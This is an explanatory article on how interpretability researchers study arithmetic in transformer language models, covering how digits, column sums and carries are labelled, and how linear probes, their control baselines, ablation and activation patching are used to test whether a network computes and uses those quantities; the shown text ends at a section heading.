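# Studying how neural networks do arithmetic by labelling digits, carries and column sums

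## Which quantities inside an arithmetic problem can be labelled?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers record the numbers inside a network while it runs, change some of them, and try to state the procedure that leads from input to output. Arithmetic differs from most of what a language model does because researchers can write down in advance what the intermediate steps should be. Anyone who adds 547 and 285 on paper works through a fixed series of digits, column sums and carries, and a researcher can calculate each of these for any pair of numbers. A *labelled intermediate quantity* is a value like these, which lies between the input and the answer in a known method and whose correct value is available for every example. Researchers can use the labels to check whether a network that adds or multiplies holds the same quantities,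 and whether its answers depend on them.

### What a transformer does with "547+285="

Nearly all the networks studied here are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts its input into *tokens*, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. If every character is a token, "547+285=" becomes eight tokens. The network converts each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this stack in terms that are still used. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each token position instead of replacing it. The running sum at each position, made up of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added, is called the *residual stream*.

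Each layer has two parts. *Attention heads* move information between positions: a head gives a weight to each position up to the current one and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there to the current vector. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. In simplified form, after *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, one layer turns the vectors h into new ones in two steps:

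h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

An *activation* is the network's vector at one layer and one token position. The 7 in 547 and the 5 in 285 are at different positions, so attention has to bring them together before the network can add them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) shows this in a four-layer network for two-digit addition, trained to use few attention links. The first layer links each answer digit to the two input digits in its column, and the next layer links it to the carry only where there is one. A network trained without that pressure also gets the same sums right, but its attention is spread over many positions and is much harder to read.

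After the last layer, the network turns the vector at "=" into a score for every token it could write next. If it adds correctly, "8" gets the highest score. The 8 is then appended to the input, and the network runs again to produce the 3 and once more to produce the 2.

Researchers use probes and interventions to connect the labels to a network's activations. A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, that learns to predict a labelled quantity from the activations. An *intervention* changes an activation during a run so that researchers can see how the output changes.

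### Digits, column sums and carries

Number the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units, and let aₖ and bₖ be the digits of the two numbers in column k. The *column sum* sₖ is what the column contains before any carry arrives. It is the only quantity whose definition differs between the two operations:

- Addition: sₖ = aₖ + bₖ
- Multiplication: sₖ = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

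The *incoming carry* cₖ is the amount that column k receives from the column to its right; the units column receives nothing, so c₀ = 0. Everything else follows:

- *Column total*: tₖ = sₖ + cₖ
- *Answer digit*: dₖ = tₖ mod 10, the last digit of the total
- *Outgoing carry*: cₖ₊₁ = ⌊tₖ / 10⌋, the total divided by ten and rounded down

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, labels addition problems with these formulas, and Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, use the multiplication version. For 547 + 285 = 832 they give:

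| Column | Column sum | Incoming carry | Column total | Answer digit | Outgoing carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 = 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 8 = 12 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 2 = 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

When two numbers are added, a carry is only ever 0 or 1, because the largest possible column total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. Multiplication has no such ceiling. In 47 × 86 = 4042, the tens column alone collects two digit products:

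| Column | Column sum | Incoming carry | Column total | Answer digit | Outgoing carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The largest carry when multiplying two two-digit numbers is 17, which occurs in 99 × 99, where the tens column totals 170. *Close enough?* (2026), an investigation of multiplication errors in language models, gives this figure for "carry potential". *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) reports incoming carries of up to 30 in products of two four-digit numbers. A probe for carries in multiplication may therefore have to distinguish dozens of values, compared with two in addition.

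As Bai and colleagues point out, the column total determines both the answer digit and the carry into the next column, so a network that stored the total would not have to store the digit and carry separately.

Papers differ in how they name these quantities, which can mislead readers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) includes the incoming carry in the "column sum", so the middle column of 199 + 199 has a sum of 19. Satariyan and colleagues leave the carry out, which would give 18. The choice affects what is being tested, because 18 depends only on the two nines in that column, while 19 also depends on the carry from the units.

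Some answers depend on a carry that passes through several columns. In 555 + 445 = 1000, the units digits sum to 10 and send a 1 to the tens. The tens digits sum to 9, and the incoming 1 raises the total to 10. The same happens in the hundreds. The answer to 555 + 444 is 999, so the leading 1 of 1000 depends on the units digits. A column whose digits sum to 8 or less never sends a carry, one whose digits sum to 10 or more always does, and one whose digits sum to 9 does so only if it receives a carry. Only ten of the hundred digit pairs sum to 9, so long chains of carries are rare in randomly drawn problems, and a network can score well on a random test without handling them.

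### Why researchers chose arithmetic

Labels for most concepts cost money and contain mistakes. To find out whether a language model represents sarcasm, for example, a researcher needs people to judge many sentences, and those people will disagree. In arithmetic, one line of code can label every carry correctly. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, say they work on arithmetic because they can name every intermediate concept. They label 51 quantities and properties for addition and 57 for multiplication.

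The supply of examples has no practical limit either. Kumar and colleagues could use all 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99. Satariyan and colleagues generated a million multiplication problems for training and skewed the sample so that products with few carries and products with many were both common. Dalton built separate sets of additions with no carry, with one isolated carry, and with a carry running through every column, along with problems whose digits look as if they should set off a long cascade but do not. Freshly made problems also help against memorisation. When Dalton searched the public post-training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for 98 test equations of each length, 76 of the two-digit ones turned up, but only one with four digits and none with six. (The search did not cover the much larger pretraining data.)

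Researchers can also use labels to sort a model's mistakes without looking inside it. Bie and colleagues tested commercial models on additions of up to 100 digits and singled out errors in which the model carried from a column total of 9 or failed to carry from a total of 10. The column totals are needed to distinguish these errors from other wrong digits.

Another reason is that arithmetic lets researchers write down rival procedures. Darade and Thorat (2026) argue in *Represented Is Not Computed* that in language and vision, the relations between parts of an input are rarely precise enough to define a candidate algorithm, so there is usually no definite hypothesis to test. Arithmetic has several candidate algorithms, each with its own intermediate values. This approach goes back to work on small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. *In-Context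 Algebra* (2025) gives a short history.

### The labels belong to one method

The formulas describe a pencil-and-paper method, which a network need not follow. People also use other methods. Pupils often multiply row by row: 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 80 = 3,760, which add up to 4,042. They carry a 4 and a 5 within the rows and a 1 twice in the final addition, whereas the column method above carries 4, 8 and 4 on the same problem. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares the row method with a different split, which for this problem would be 40 × 86 + 7 × 86, or 3,440 + 602, with only one carry in the final addition.

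A method can also use the same columns but work from left to right. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, *GASING*. On 47 × 86, it starts with the hundreds column sum, 32. The tens column sum, 80, gives a digit of 0 and a carry of 8, which raises the 32 to 40. The units column sum, 42, gives a digit of 2 and a carry of 4, which changes the tens digit from 0 to 4 and makes the answer 4042. The column sums match those in the table, but the tens digit is briefly 0, a value it never has in the right-to-left method.

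A network may still multiply in steps even if a probe finds no carry of 8 in it. The steps may be different, and some networks use procedures that no school teaches. Dalton states that the study does not assume a single conventional algorithm inside the model.

A positive probe result also needs careful interpretation, because every labelled quantity is a function of the same few input digits. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with 23 × 17 = 391. The units product 3 × 7 = 21 fixes both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2. A probe for the carry may therefore succeed by detecting the product 21, or the digits 3 and 7, in a network that never computes the carry as a separate quantity. It would be premature to infer the network's method from either a positive or a negative result alone.

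### Tokens and digit order decide where a quantity could sit

Before looking for a carry, a researcher has to choose a position and a layer, and the choice depends on how the network tokenizes numbers. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 use one token per digit, while GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 split numbers into groups of three digits from the left, with any remainder at the end. Llama 3.1 8B, a frequent subject of interpretability work, also groups digits in threes from the left, according to *IGC* (2025). For that model, "547+285=" is four tokens and the answer, 832, is one. The model therefore has to produce all three answer digits from a single vector at "=", and no column has its own position. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) restricts its addition experiments to Llama because one-token answers avoid the complications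 of producing a number over several tokens.

When a tokeniser groups the digits of longer numbers from the left, tokens in the same position can cover different columns in the addends and the answer. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, give the example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The first addend splits into 830, 208 and 0, the second into 352, 945 and 6, and the answer into 118, 315 and 36. The last token of each addend holds only the units, but the last token of the answer holds the tens and units. When Singh and Strouse inserted commas to force grouping from the right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on such additions rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. They tested models from 2023, but the misalignment remains wherever a tokeniser groups from the left.

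Digit order also matters, because a network that writes 1000 in the usual order has to predict the 1 at the "=" sign, and that digit depends on a chain of carries starting in the units column. If the network writes the units first, it can easily recover each carry from the column it has just finished. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) works through the difficult case, where the two digits of the previous column sum to 9. That column passed on a carry if its answer digit is 0, but not if it is 9. Bai and colleagues train their networks on numbers with the units first. Satariyan and colleagues keep the usual order but put a space between digits. Since a transformer predicts each token from the position before it, it predicts every answer digit after the first at a space, where it can represent a carry separately from the digits.

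The digit order that suits the written method does not necessarily suit a model trained on ordinary text. When Dalton asked the final version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct to write its answers backwards, its accuracy was 56.9%. Its accuracy in the normal order was 85.9%, but on a different set of problems.

### Three questions about one carry

Darade and Thorat separate three questions that are often conflated: whether a network can do a task, whether it represents a given quantity, and whether it uses that quantity to produce the answer. One such quantity is the carry from the units to the tens in 547 + 285. Correct answers on sums absent from the training data show that the network can do the task, but not that it represents the carry, since it could reach 832 another way. To answer the second question, a researcher needs a probe that can predict the carry from the network's activations across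 many problems. The probe may succeed even if later layers don't use the carry, so its success doesn't answer the third question.

Answering the third question requires an intervention, and we can use the formulas to predict its result. If the network uses this carry as the written method does, switching it from 1 to 0 should lower the tens total from 13 to 12. The tens digit should change from 3 to 2, the carry into the hundreds should stay 1, and the network should answer 822.

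## What does a probe for a carry or a column sum measure?

If a probe correctly predicts the carry from the units to the tens on additions it was not trained on, the carry is *decodable* from the network's activations. The network may have computed the carry, or it may only have copied the two units digits to one place, where the probe adds them.

### Training and scoring a probe

The researcher first picks a quantity, a layer and a token position. Researchers usually don't know in advance which layer to look at, so they commonly train a separate probe for each. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) did this at the last token of the prompt in a 32-layer model. It used 80% of the problems for training and 20% for testing, and averaged the scores over five runs. Dalton also varied the column, the token position and the version of the model, and trained 7,744 probes in total.

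Call the activation h. For a carry in addition, which is 0 or 1, the usual probe is a logistic regression:

P(carry = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probability is high for problems with a carry and low for the rest. The probe predicts a carry whenever w·h + b is above zero. For an answer digit there are ten sets of weights, one per digit, and the prediction is the digit with the highest wᵢ·h + bᵢ. For a column sum or column total, researchers can use linear regression, which predicts a number directly:

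t̂ = w·h + b

Most add a penalty on large weights. Each of Dalton's activations contains 4,096 numbers and the training set had at most 192 problems, so a probe without this penalty could fit all of them by chance.

The score for a carry or a digit is the share of correct predictions on the test problems. For regression it is usually

R² = 1 − Σ(t − t̂)² / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average of the true values. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on predicting the average every time.

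A probe's accuracy can depend as much on the form of the probe as on the activation. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and probed for the first digit of its answer. A linear regression rounded to the nearest whole number did badly at every layer, but a ten-way logistic probe on the same activations reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers. A researcher who had tried only the regression might have concluded that the activations did not encode the digit.

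### What a raw score has to beat

A probe that predicts a carry with 75% accuracy may have found less than it seems to, because always guessing "no carry" is right 55% of the time if both digits in the units column are random, with every value from 0 to 9 equally likely. Of the 100 possible pairs, 45 sum to 10 or more.

Someone who sees only the first digit, a, can do much better. Exactly a of the ten possible second digits produce a carry, which gives it a probability of a/10. The best guess is right with probability a/10 or 1 − a/10, whichever is larger. Averaged over the digits 0 to 9, that comes to

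(1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 10 = 0.75

So a probe can score 75% on an activation that contains one digit of the pair and no trace of the other.

A probe with partial information can be even more accurate on carries further left. The tens digits settle the carry into the hundreds unless they sum to 9, which happens in 10% of cases. In those cases the carry depends on the units, and a guess of "no carry" is right 55% of the time. A probe with no access to the units can therefore reach 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.55, or 95.5%. The problems where the tens digits sum to 9 test whether the probe has information about the units, so it makes sense to score them separately.

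A regression can likewise score well while ignoring the carry. The total in the tens column is a column sum between 0 and 18 plus a carry of 0 or 1. With random digits, the column sum has a variance of 16.5 and the carry has a variance of about 0.25. A regression that predicts the total from the column sum alone therefore has an R² of 0.985.

### A linear probe can compute a carry itself

The units column produces a carry exactly when a₀ + b₀ is at least 10. Imagine a network that has copied both digits to one token position and done nothing else with them. Suppose also that a linear probe can read each digit there, so that u·h = a₀ for some set of weights u, and v·h = b₀ for another set v. Now choose w = u + v and b = −9.5. The carry probe then computes

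w·h + b = a₀ + b₀ − 9.5

The probe computes the sum of the two digits minus 9.5, which is 2.5 for 7 + 5 and −0.5 for 4 + 5. The result is positive for every pair of digits that produces a carry and negative for every other pair, so the probe scores 100% even though the network has never added anything.

Longer chains of carries do not change the argument. The carry into column k is 1 exactly when

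Σ 10^i × (aᵢ + bᵢ) ≥ 10^k, summed over all columns i to the right of k

In 547 + 285, there is a carry into the hundreds because 10 × (4 + 8) + (7 + 5) = 132, which is at least 100. A logistic probe also compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so it could compute this carry from the stored digits. Noise limits how accurately it can do so. An error of 0.1 in the stored tens digit changes the sum as much as an error of 1 in the units digit, which matters most when the sum is close to the threshold. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) probes for digits, incoming carries and a continuous value of this kind, which models the amount accumulated from the context.

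A linear probe can predict some labels from stored digits more accurately than others. The scores below assume that the digits are random, that the probe can read them perfectly, and that the network has computed nothing from them.

| Label | Type of probe | Score possible from the digits alone |
|---|---|---|
| Carry in addition | Logistic | 100% |
| Column sum in addition | Linear regression | R² = 1 |
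| Column sum in multiplication | Linear regression | R² = 0.83 |
| Units digit of a sum | Linear regression | R² = 0 |
| Units digit of a sum | Ten-way logistic | at least 75% |

A column sum in multiplication consists of products such as 4 × 6, and no weighted sum of two digits equals their product in general. The closest linear formula for a × b is 4.5a + 4.5b − 20.25, which follows the product fairly well overall but gives 60.75 for 9 × 9 and −20.25 for 0 × 0. The R² of the linear fit is the same for a sum of several products, since each digit occurs in only one product per column. A probe with an R² of 0.8 for a column sum is therefore no evidence of multiplication, but a probe with an R² close to 1 must be using something beyond linearly stored digits.

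The units digit of a sum is difficult for another reason: it returns to 0 when the sum reaches 10. Whatever the first digit is, all ten answers remain equally likely, so there is no trend for regression to fit. A ten-way probe can still get most cases right by matching answers 4 to 9 to the sums 4 to 9, and answers 0 to 3 to the sums 10 to 13. Those ten sums cover 75 of the 100 digit pairs.

A linear probe cannot get the last digit of every sum right. Its score for answer 0 minus its score for answer 5 is a contribution from the first digit plus a contribution from the second. This difference would have to be positive for 0 + 0 and 5 + 5, which end in 0, and negative for 0 + 5 and 5 + 0, which end in 5. But both pairs of sums have the same digits in each position, so their differences add up to the same total, which cannot be both positive and negative.

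### Controls, and what each one rules out

The simplest control is the majority baseline, the accuracy from always guessing the most common label. In Dalton's test set it was 57.3% for the incoming carry at the end of the prompt, so a probe can score above 50% there without using any information from the activations.

A stricter control trains the same kind of probe on the raw inputs, without the network. How useful this is depends on how the researcher encodes the inputs. If the researcher enters 547 and 285 as two whole numbers, a linear probe cannot isolate the 7 and the 5, so it will predict the carry poorly and make the network's activations look impressive by comparison. The fair control for carries gives the probe the six digits separately, and it can then score 100%.

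Researchers can also probe an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Its layers still mix the tokens and compute many nonlinear functions of the digits, and a probe may find a combination of these that resembles a carry or a product. Darade and Thorat found several of their arithmetic quantities substantially decodable before training. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that this is expected, because a linear probe can recover almost any sufficiently smooth quantity from enough random features. In their simulation with two hidden variables, a probe on an untrained network about 100 units wide reached an R² near 1, as high as on a trained one.

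Kutluozen and colleagues propose also running the prediction backwards, from the variables to the activation. In networks 1,024 units wide, the two variables explained about 20% of the variation in the untrained activations. After training they explained 78%, or 99% with a strong penalty on large weights. This tests whether the variables explain most of the variation in the activation. A network could use a carry that accounts for a tiny part of its activity, so I would not treat a low backward score as evidence that the carry is unused.

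*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) refines the untrained control by keeping one property of the trained weights at a time and randomising the rest.

*Control tasks* address a different worry, that the probe has memorised its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, in work on parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising words. They called the gap between accuracy on the real tags and accuracy on the random ones *selectivity*. On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer could memorise more of the random tags, and scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5.

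An arithmetic control task would assign a random 0 or 1 to each of the 100 pairs of units digits. A linear probe given only the two digits has 19 adjustable numbers to fit 100 arbitrary labels, so it would do badly on the control task while scoring 100% on the real carry. Its selectivity would be high even though it does the addition itself. Control tasks can therefore expose a probe that memorises labels, but not one that computes an easy function. Another problem is that the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the activations came from a random model.

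A probe can also score well because of how the problems were chosen. Dalton balanced the training and test sets by the number of carries, which keeps problems with many carries from being rare but also creates correlations between carries. If two-digit additions with zero, one and two carries are equally common, the two columns have the same outgoing carry in two thirds of the problems, so a probe can guess one from the other. Multiplication has such correlations even without balancing, because each digit contributes to several columns. When Satariyan and colleagues swap activations between problems with different incoming carries, they match the problems on column sum, and the match is exact in 90–96% of cases.

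A probe could pass a test on new problems by memorising the carry for each pair of units digits. There are 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and a training set with a random 80% of them contains each pair of units digits about 80 times. Holding out whole operands or digit pairs prevents the probe from passing by memorisation, but a probe that adds the digits and applies a threshold will still pass.

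Sun and colleagues compared layers to check whether their probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5 of Gemma, nonlinear probes recovered the individual digits of both operands with 88–100% accuracy, but probes for the answer succeeded only in much deeper layers. The argument is that if the answer probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded at layer 5 too. This evidence is reasonable but not decisive, because the answer probes had only 560 training problems, and a probe may need more examples to learn addition than to read a digit.

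### How powerful should a probe be?

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes, since a simple probe has less room to do the work itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

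H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before the representation is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's errors can only make the representation's information about the label look smaller than it is, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds the structure and one that learns the task.

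The argument is correct about information, but it makes the question about carries trivial. The carry from the units has 0.99 bits of uncertainty before the digits are known and none afterwards. The prompt therefore contains all the information about every carry, and no layer can add to it, as Pimentel and colleagues prove for sentences in general. A powerful enough probe would find the carry in any layer that still encodes the digits, whether or not the network had computed it. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and call for a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

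Researchers still disagree about which probes to use. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) accepts nonlinear probes, but counts a family of them as principled only if the family stays the same when the activations are written in different linear coordinates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends the simplest adequate probe and describes Voita and Titov's 2020 compromise, which scores a probe on both its accuracy and its complexity.

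In arithmetic, whether a probe is too powerful depends on how much computation separates the label from the digits the network has merely copied, so a general ranking of probes by power is not enough. A linear probe is weak by most standards, but it can compute any carry in addition from well-stored digits, though it cannot compute a product. Researchers can work out how much computation a label requires before they train anything.

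### The label decides what a probe can find

The effect of a poorly chosen label can be mistaken for a fact about the model, as the history of probes for whole numbers shows. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) used 9,000 addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, 1,000 for each length. They trained linear regressions on activations from two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. Correlation and R² were high at all layers, but fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number. Probes with a hidden layer showed no clear advantage.

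The two results are compatible because the numbers differ so much in size. If the numbers of each length are uniformly random, a prediction based only on how many digits a number has reaches an R² of about 0.99. Zhu and colleagues saw something close to this in the first layer of Llama 2 7B, where numbers of the same length received nearly the same prediction. Predictions from intermediate layers were more precise. The encoded value also had some influence on the output. When the researchers pushed Mistral's activations along the probe's direction in six consecutive layers, the model gave a larger answer in up to 73% of cases. This is a loose criterion, since any larger number counted as a success.

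Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, replaced the value with its digits. They had noticed that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if single digits had gone wrong. They fed the numbers up to 2,000 to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, took the activation at the last token, and trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on the other 200. Their *circular probe* uses linear regression to map the activation to a point on a circle, where digit t in base b has the position

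(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

The angle of the predicted point gives the digit. On this circle 9 lies next to 0, which suits a quantity that wraps round.

A prediction counted as correct only if every digit was right. Averaged over all layers from the third onwards, base 10 scored 0.91 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral. Base 5 scored 0.67 and 0.72, and the other bases from 2 to 14 scored 0.16 or below. Binary is at a disadvantage because it needs up to 11 correct digits, but bases 13 and 14 also scored poorly, though they need only three digits, one fewer than base 10. Placing the whole number on one circle of 2,000 positions worked in under 1% of cases.

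Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses these digits. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change that digit by 5. Moving the 7, for example, should turn 375 into 325. Llama gave exactly the expected number in 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, and an exact or close number in about half. A comparable edit along a linear value direction produced the exact result less than 1% of the time. The circular digits therefore have some effect on the output, but they are probably not the model's only representation of the number.

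Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) later showed, in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, that the whole value was recoverable. They built a probe from sine and cosine waves of many frequencies and applied it to the *input embeddings*, the vectors a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer, of the numbers 0 to 999. In most of the models they tried, the probe identified numbers absent from its training data with near-perfect accuracy, while linear regression did far worse. The same probe scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings. It also scored low on one model, OLMo 2 32B, but that model still added well, so the low score probably reflects a mismatch between probe and model.

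*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to every layer of six models, using ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Accuracy on unseen numbers was above 90% in most cases. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on synthetic maths prompts, but probes trained on those prompts transferred poorly to ordinary text. These probes all recover numbers that appear in the prompt, so the results show how models store their inputs but not whether they compute carries.

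How a model stores digits affects what we can conclude from a carry probe. If each digit were available only as a point on a single circle, a linear probe could not compute the carry by adding the digits and comparing the sum with a threshold. To separate sums of 9 from sums of 10 for every pair, the value it assigns to a digit would have to rise at each step from 0 to 9, but any linear function of position on a circle rises on one half and falls on the other. In that case, a linear probe that predicted the carry perfectly would have to be using more than the stored digits. If digits are stored as waves of enough different frequencies, as in the embeddings that Kadlčík and colleagues studied, a linear probe can recover each digit's ordinary value and so compute the carry.

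## If a quantity can be read from a network, does the network use it?

To test whether a network uses a carry that a probe can decode, researchers can delete information from the network's activations, replace it with information from another problem, or push an activation in a chosen direction. These interventions support different conclusions, and all of them can give misleading results.

### Deleting information

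*Ablation* overwrites an activation with something uninformative. A vector of zeros is the simplest choice, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the activation's average over a dataset a slightly more principled choice.

Overwriting a whole activation deletes the digits along with the carry. A more selective method, *amnesic probing*, removes only what a probe reads. If w is the probe's list of weights, *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the edit as

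h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Afterwards, w·h̃ is zero for every problem, so this probe can no longer distinguish a carry from no carry. A new probe might still detect the carry along another direction, so researchers often repeat the step several times.

If deleting the direction from which the carry can be read causes carry errors, something in that direction was necessary. The deletion may also have done general damage, so it should be compared with deleting a random direction. If the network still adds correctly, the carry may be unused, but the network may also hold a second copy or recompute the carry from the digits in a later layer. When McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated one attention layer of a language model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), another layer made up for part of the loss, about 70% by Heimersheim and Nanda's account. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024)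 found the same effect, though imperfect and noisy, for single attention heads on ordinary text.

A network may use a quantity even if deleting the direction a probe finds for it does not lower accuracy. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. The number of open brackets at any point is as easy to label as a carry, and probes could decode it. On the harder versions of the task, deleting the probe's direction did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its opening partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one. But the decoded directions did contribute to the calculation that determines where attention goes, as Sharma and colleagues found when they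 intervened on that calculation.

### Replacing information

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another problem. The *source* problem supplies the activation and the *target* problem receives it. With 346 + 237 = 583 as the source and 341 + 232 = 573 as the target, the steps are:

1. Run the network on the source and save its activation at one layer and token position.
2. Run it on the target, and overwrite the activation at the same place with the saved one.
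3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the answer with 573 and 583.

Both problems are three-digit additions with the same hundreds and tens digits. Replacing an activation from one problem with the corresponding activation from the other keeps what the problems share, so any change in the answer must come from the units digits or something computed from them. Ablation lacks this control because it can also remove information about the shared digits.

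Patching can test whether an activation is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour. Suppose a network solves one problem but fails on an altered version of it. If copying an activation from the first run into the second restores the right behaviour, that activation was sufficient, given everything else in the second run. If copying an activation from the second run into the first breaks the behaviour, the activation it replaced was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to illustrate that neither result implies the other.

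With carries, testing whether a component is necessary can give a different result from testing whether it is sufficient. When the tens digits sum to 9, the hundreds column receives a carry only if the units column has sent one to the tens. A network might have one component for "the tens sum to 9" and another for "the units send a carry". Removing either signal from a problem that has both makes the answer wrong, but inserting only one into a problem that has neither changes nothing, so a search for sufficient components would miss them. If instead two components hold copies of the same carry and one copy is enough, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one to a run that has neither corrects the answer.

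Scoring patches by accuracy can miss one that moves the network only halfway towards a new digit. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two *logits*, the scores the network gives to possible next tokens. In the example, this is the logit for 8 minus the logit for 7 at the tens digit. The difference also grows if a patch damages the network and lowers the logit for 7, so it helps to check how often the network writes the complete predicted answer.

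### Pairs of problems with a predicted answer

Labels let researchers say in advance what a swap should do. No two additions can differ in a carry alone, because the digits determine the carry. A researcher can, however, hold fixed everything else that bears on the rest of the answer. The pair above does this in three ways:

- The tens and hundreds digits are the same in both problems.
- The units digit of the answer is 3 in both, since 1 + 2 = 3 and 6 + 7 = 13. A network that has already written the 3 cannot tell the problems apart by looking at it.
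- The tens digits sum to 7. With a carry the total is 8, so the hundreds column receives nothing in either case.

Flipping the incoming carry from 0 to 1 must therefore change only the tens digit, from 7 to 8, turning 573 into 583. The opposite swap must turn 583 into 573. Dalton built pairs of this kind for Olmo 3, but the swaps rarely produced the complete predicted answer.

This pair has a weakness: 583 is also the source's own answer. A patch that copied the finished tens digit would pass the test without showing anything about carries. A source with different digits in the other columns solves the problem. Take 526 + 117 = 643, which also sends a carry from the units and also has a units digit of 3. Its tens column sum is 3 and its tens total is 4. Each hypothesis about the patched activation now predicts a different answer to 341 + 232:

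| What the network takes from the source | New tens digit | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 + 0 = 7 | 573 |
| The incoming carry | 7 + 1 = 8 | 583 |
| The tens column sum | 3 + 0 = 3 | 533 |
| The tens column total, or the finished digit | 4 | 543 |
| The whole answer | 4 | 643 |

Satariyan and colleagues note that because their multiplication problems match on column sum, a successful swap between them cannot distinguish the carry from the column total.

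Two further cases make the test stricter. The source 340 + 233 has different units digits but the same carry, 0, so swapping in its carry should change nothing. The target 341 + 252 = 593 has tens digits that sum to 9, so an incoming carry must change two digits and give 603. If the network answered 503, the patch would have affected the calculation of the tens digit but not of the next carry.

### Patching a single route

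An ordinary patch affects everything computed later from the changed activation. If a patch at the tens position changes the hundreds digit, the information may have reached the hundreds calculation directly or through a third position. *Path patching* distinguishes these cases.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes path patching. The researcher patches a sending component, holds the other attention heads at their original values so that the change cannot spread through them, and records what the receiving component would compute. In a final run, the researcher gives only the receiver its recorded value, so any change in the output has come by the chosen route. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) used the method to test whether information passes between particular pairs of components, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turned it into a formal test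 of claims about which routes matter.

Only attention moves information between positions, so a researcher can also patch what one position reads from another. Each position has a *key*, which determines how much attention it receives, and a *value*, which is the information other positions take from it. The researcher can replace the keys and values that the answer position reads from one input position without changing the activation at that input position. If the answer doesn't change, this route doesn't carry the information that differs between the two problems, though the network may still use that information elsewhere.

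### Pushing along a probe's direction

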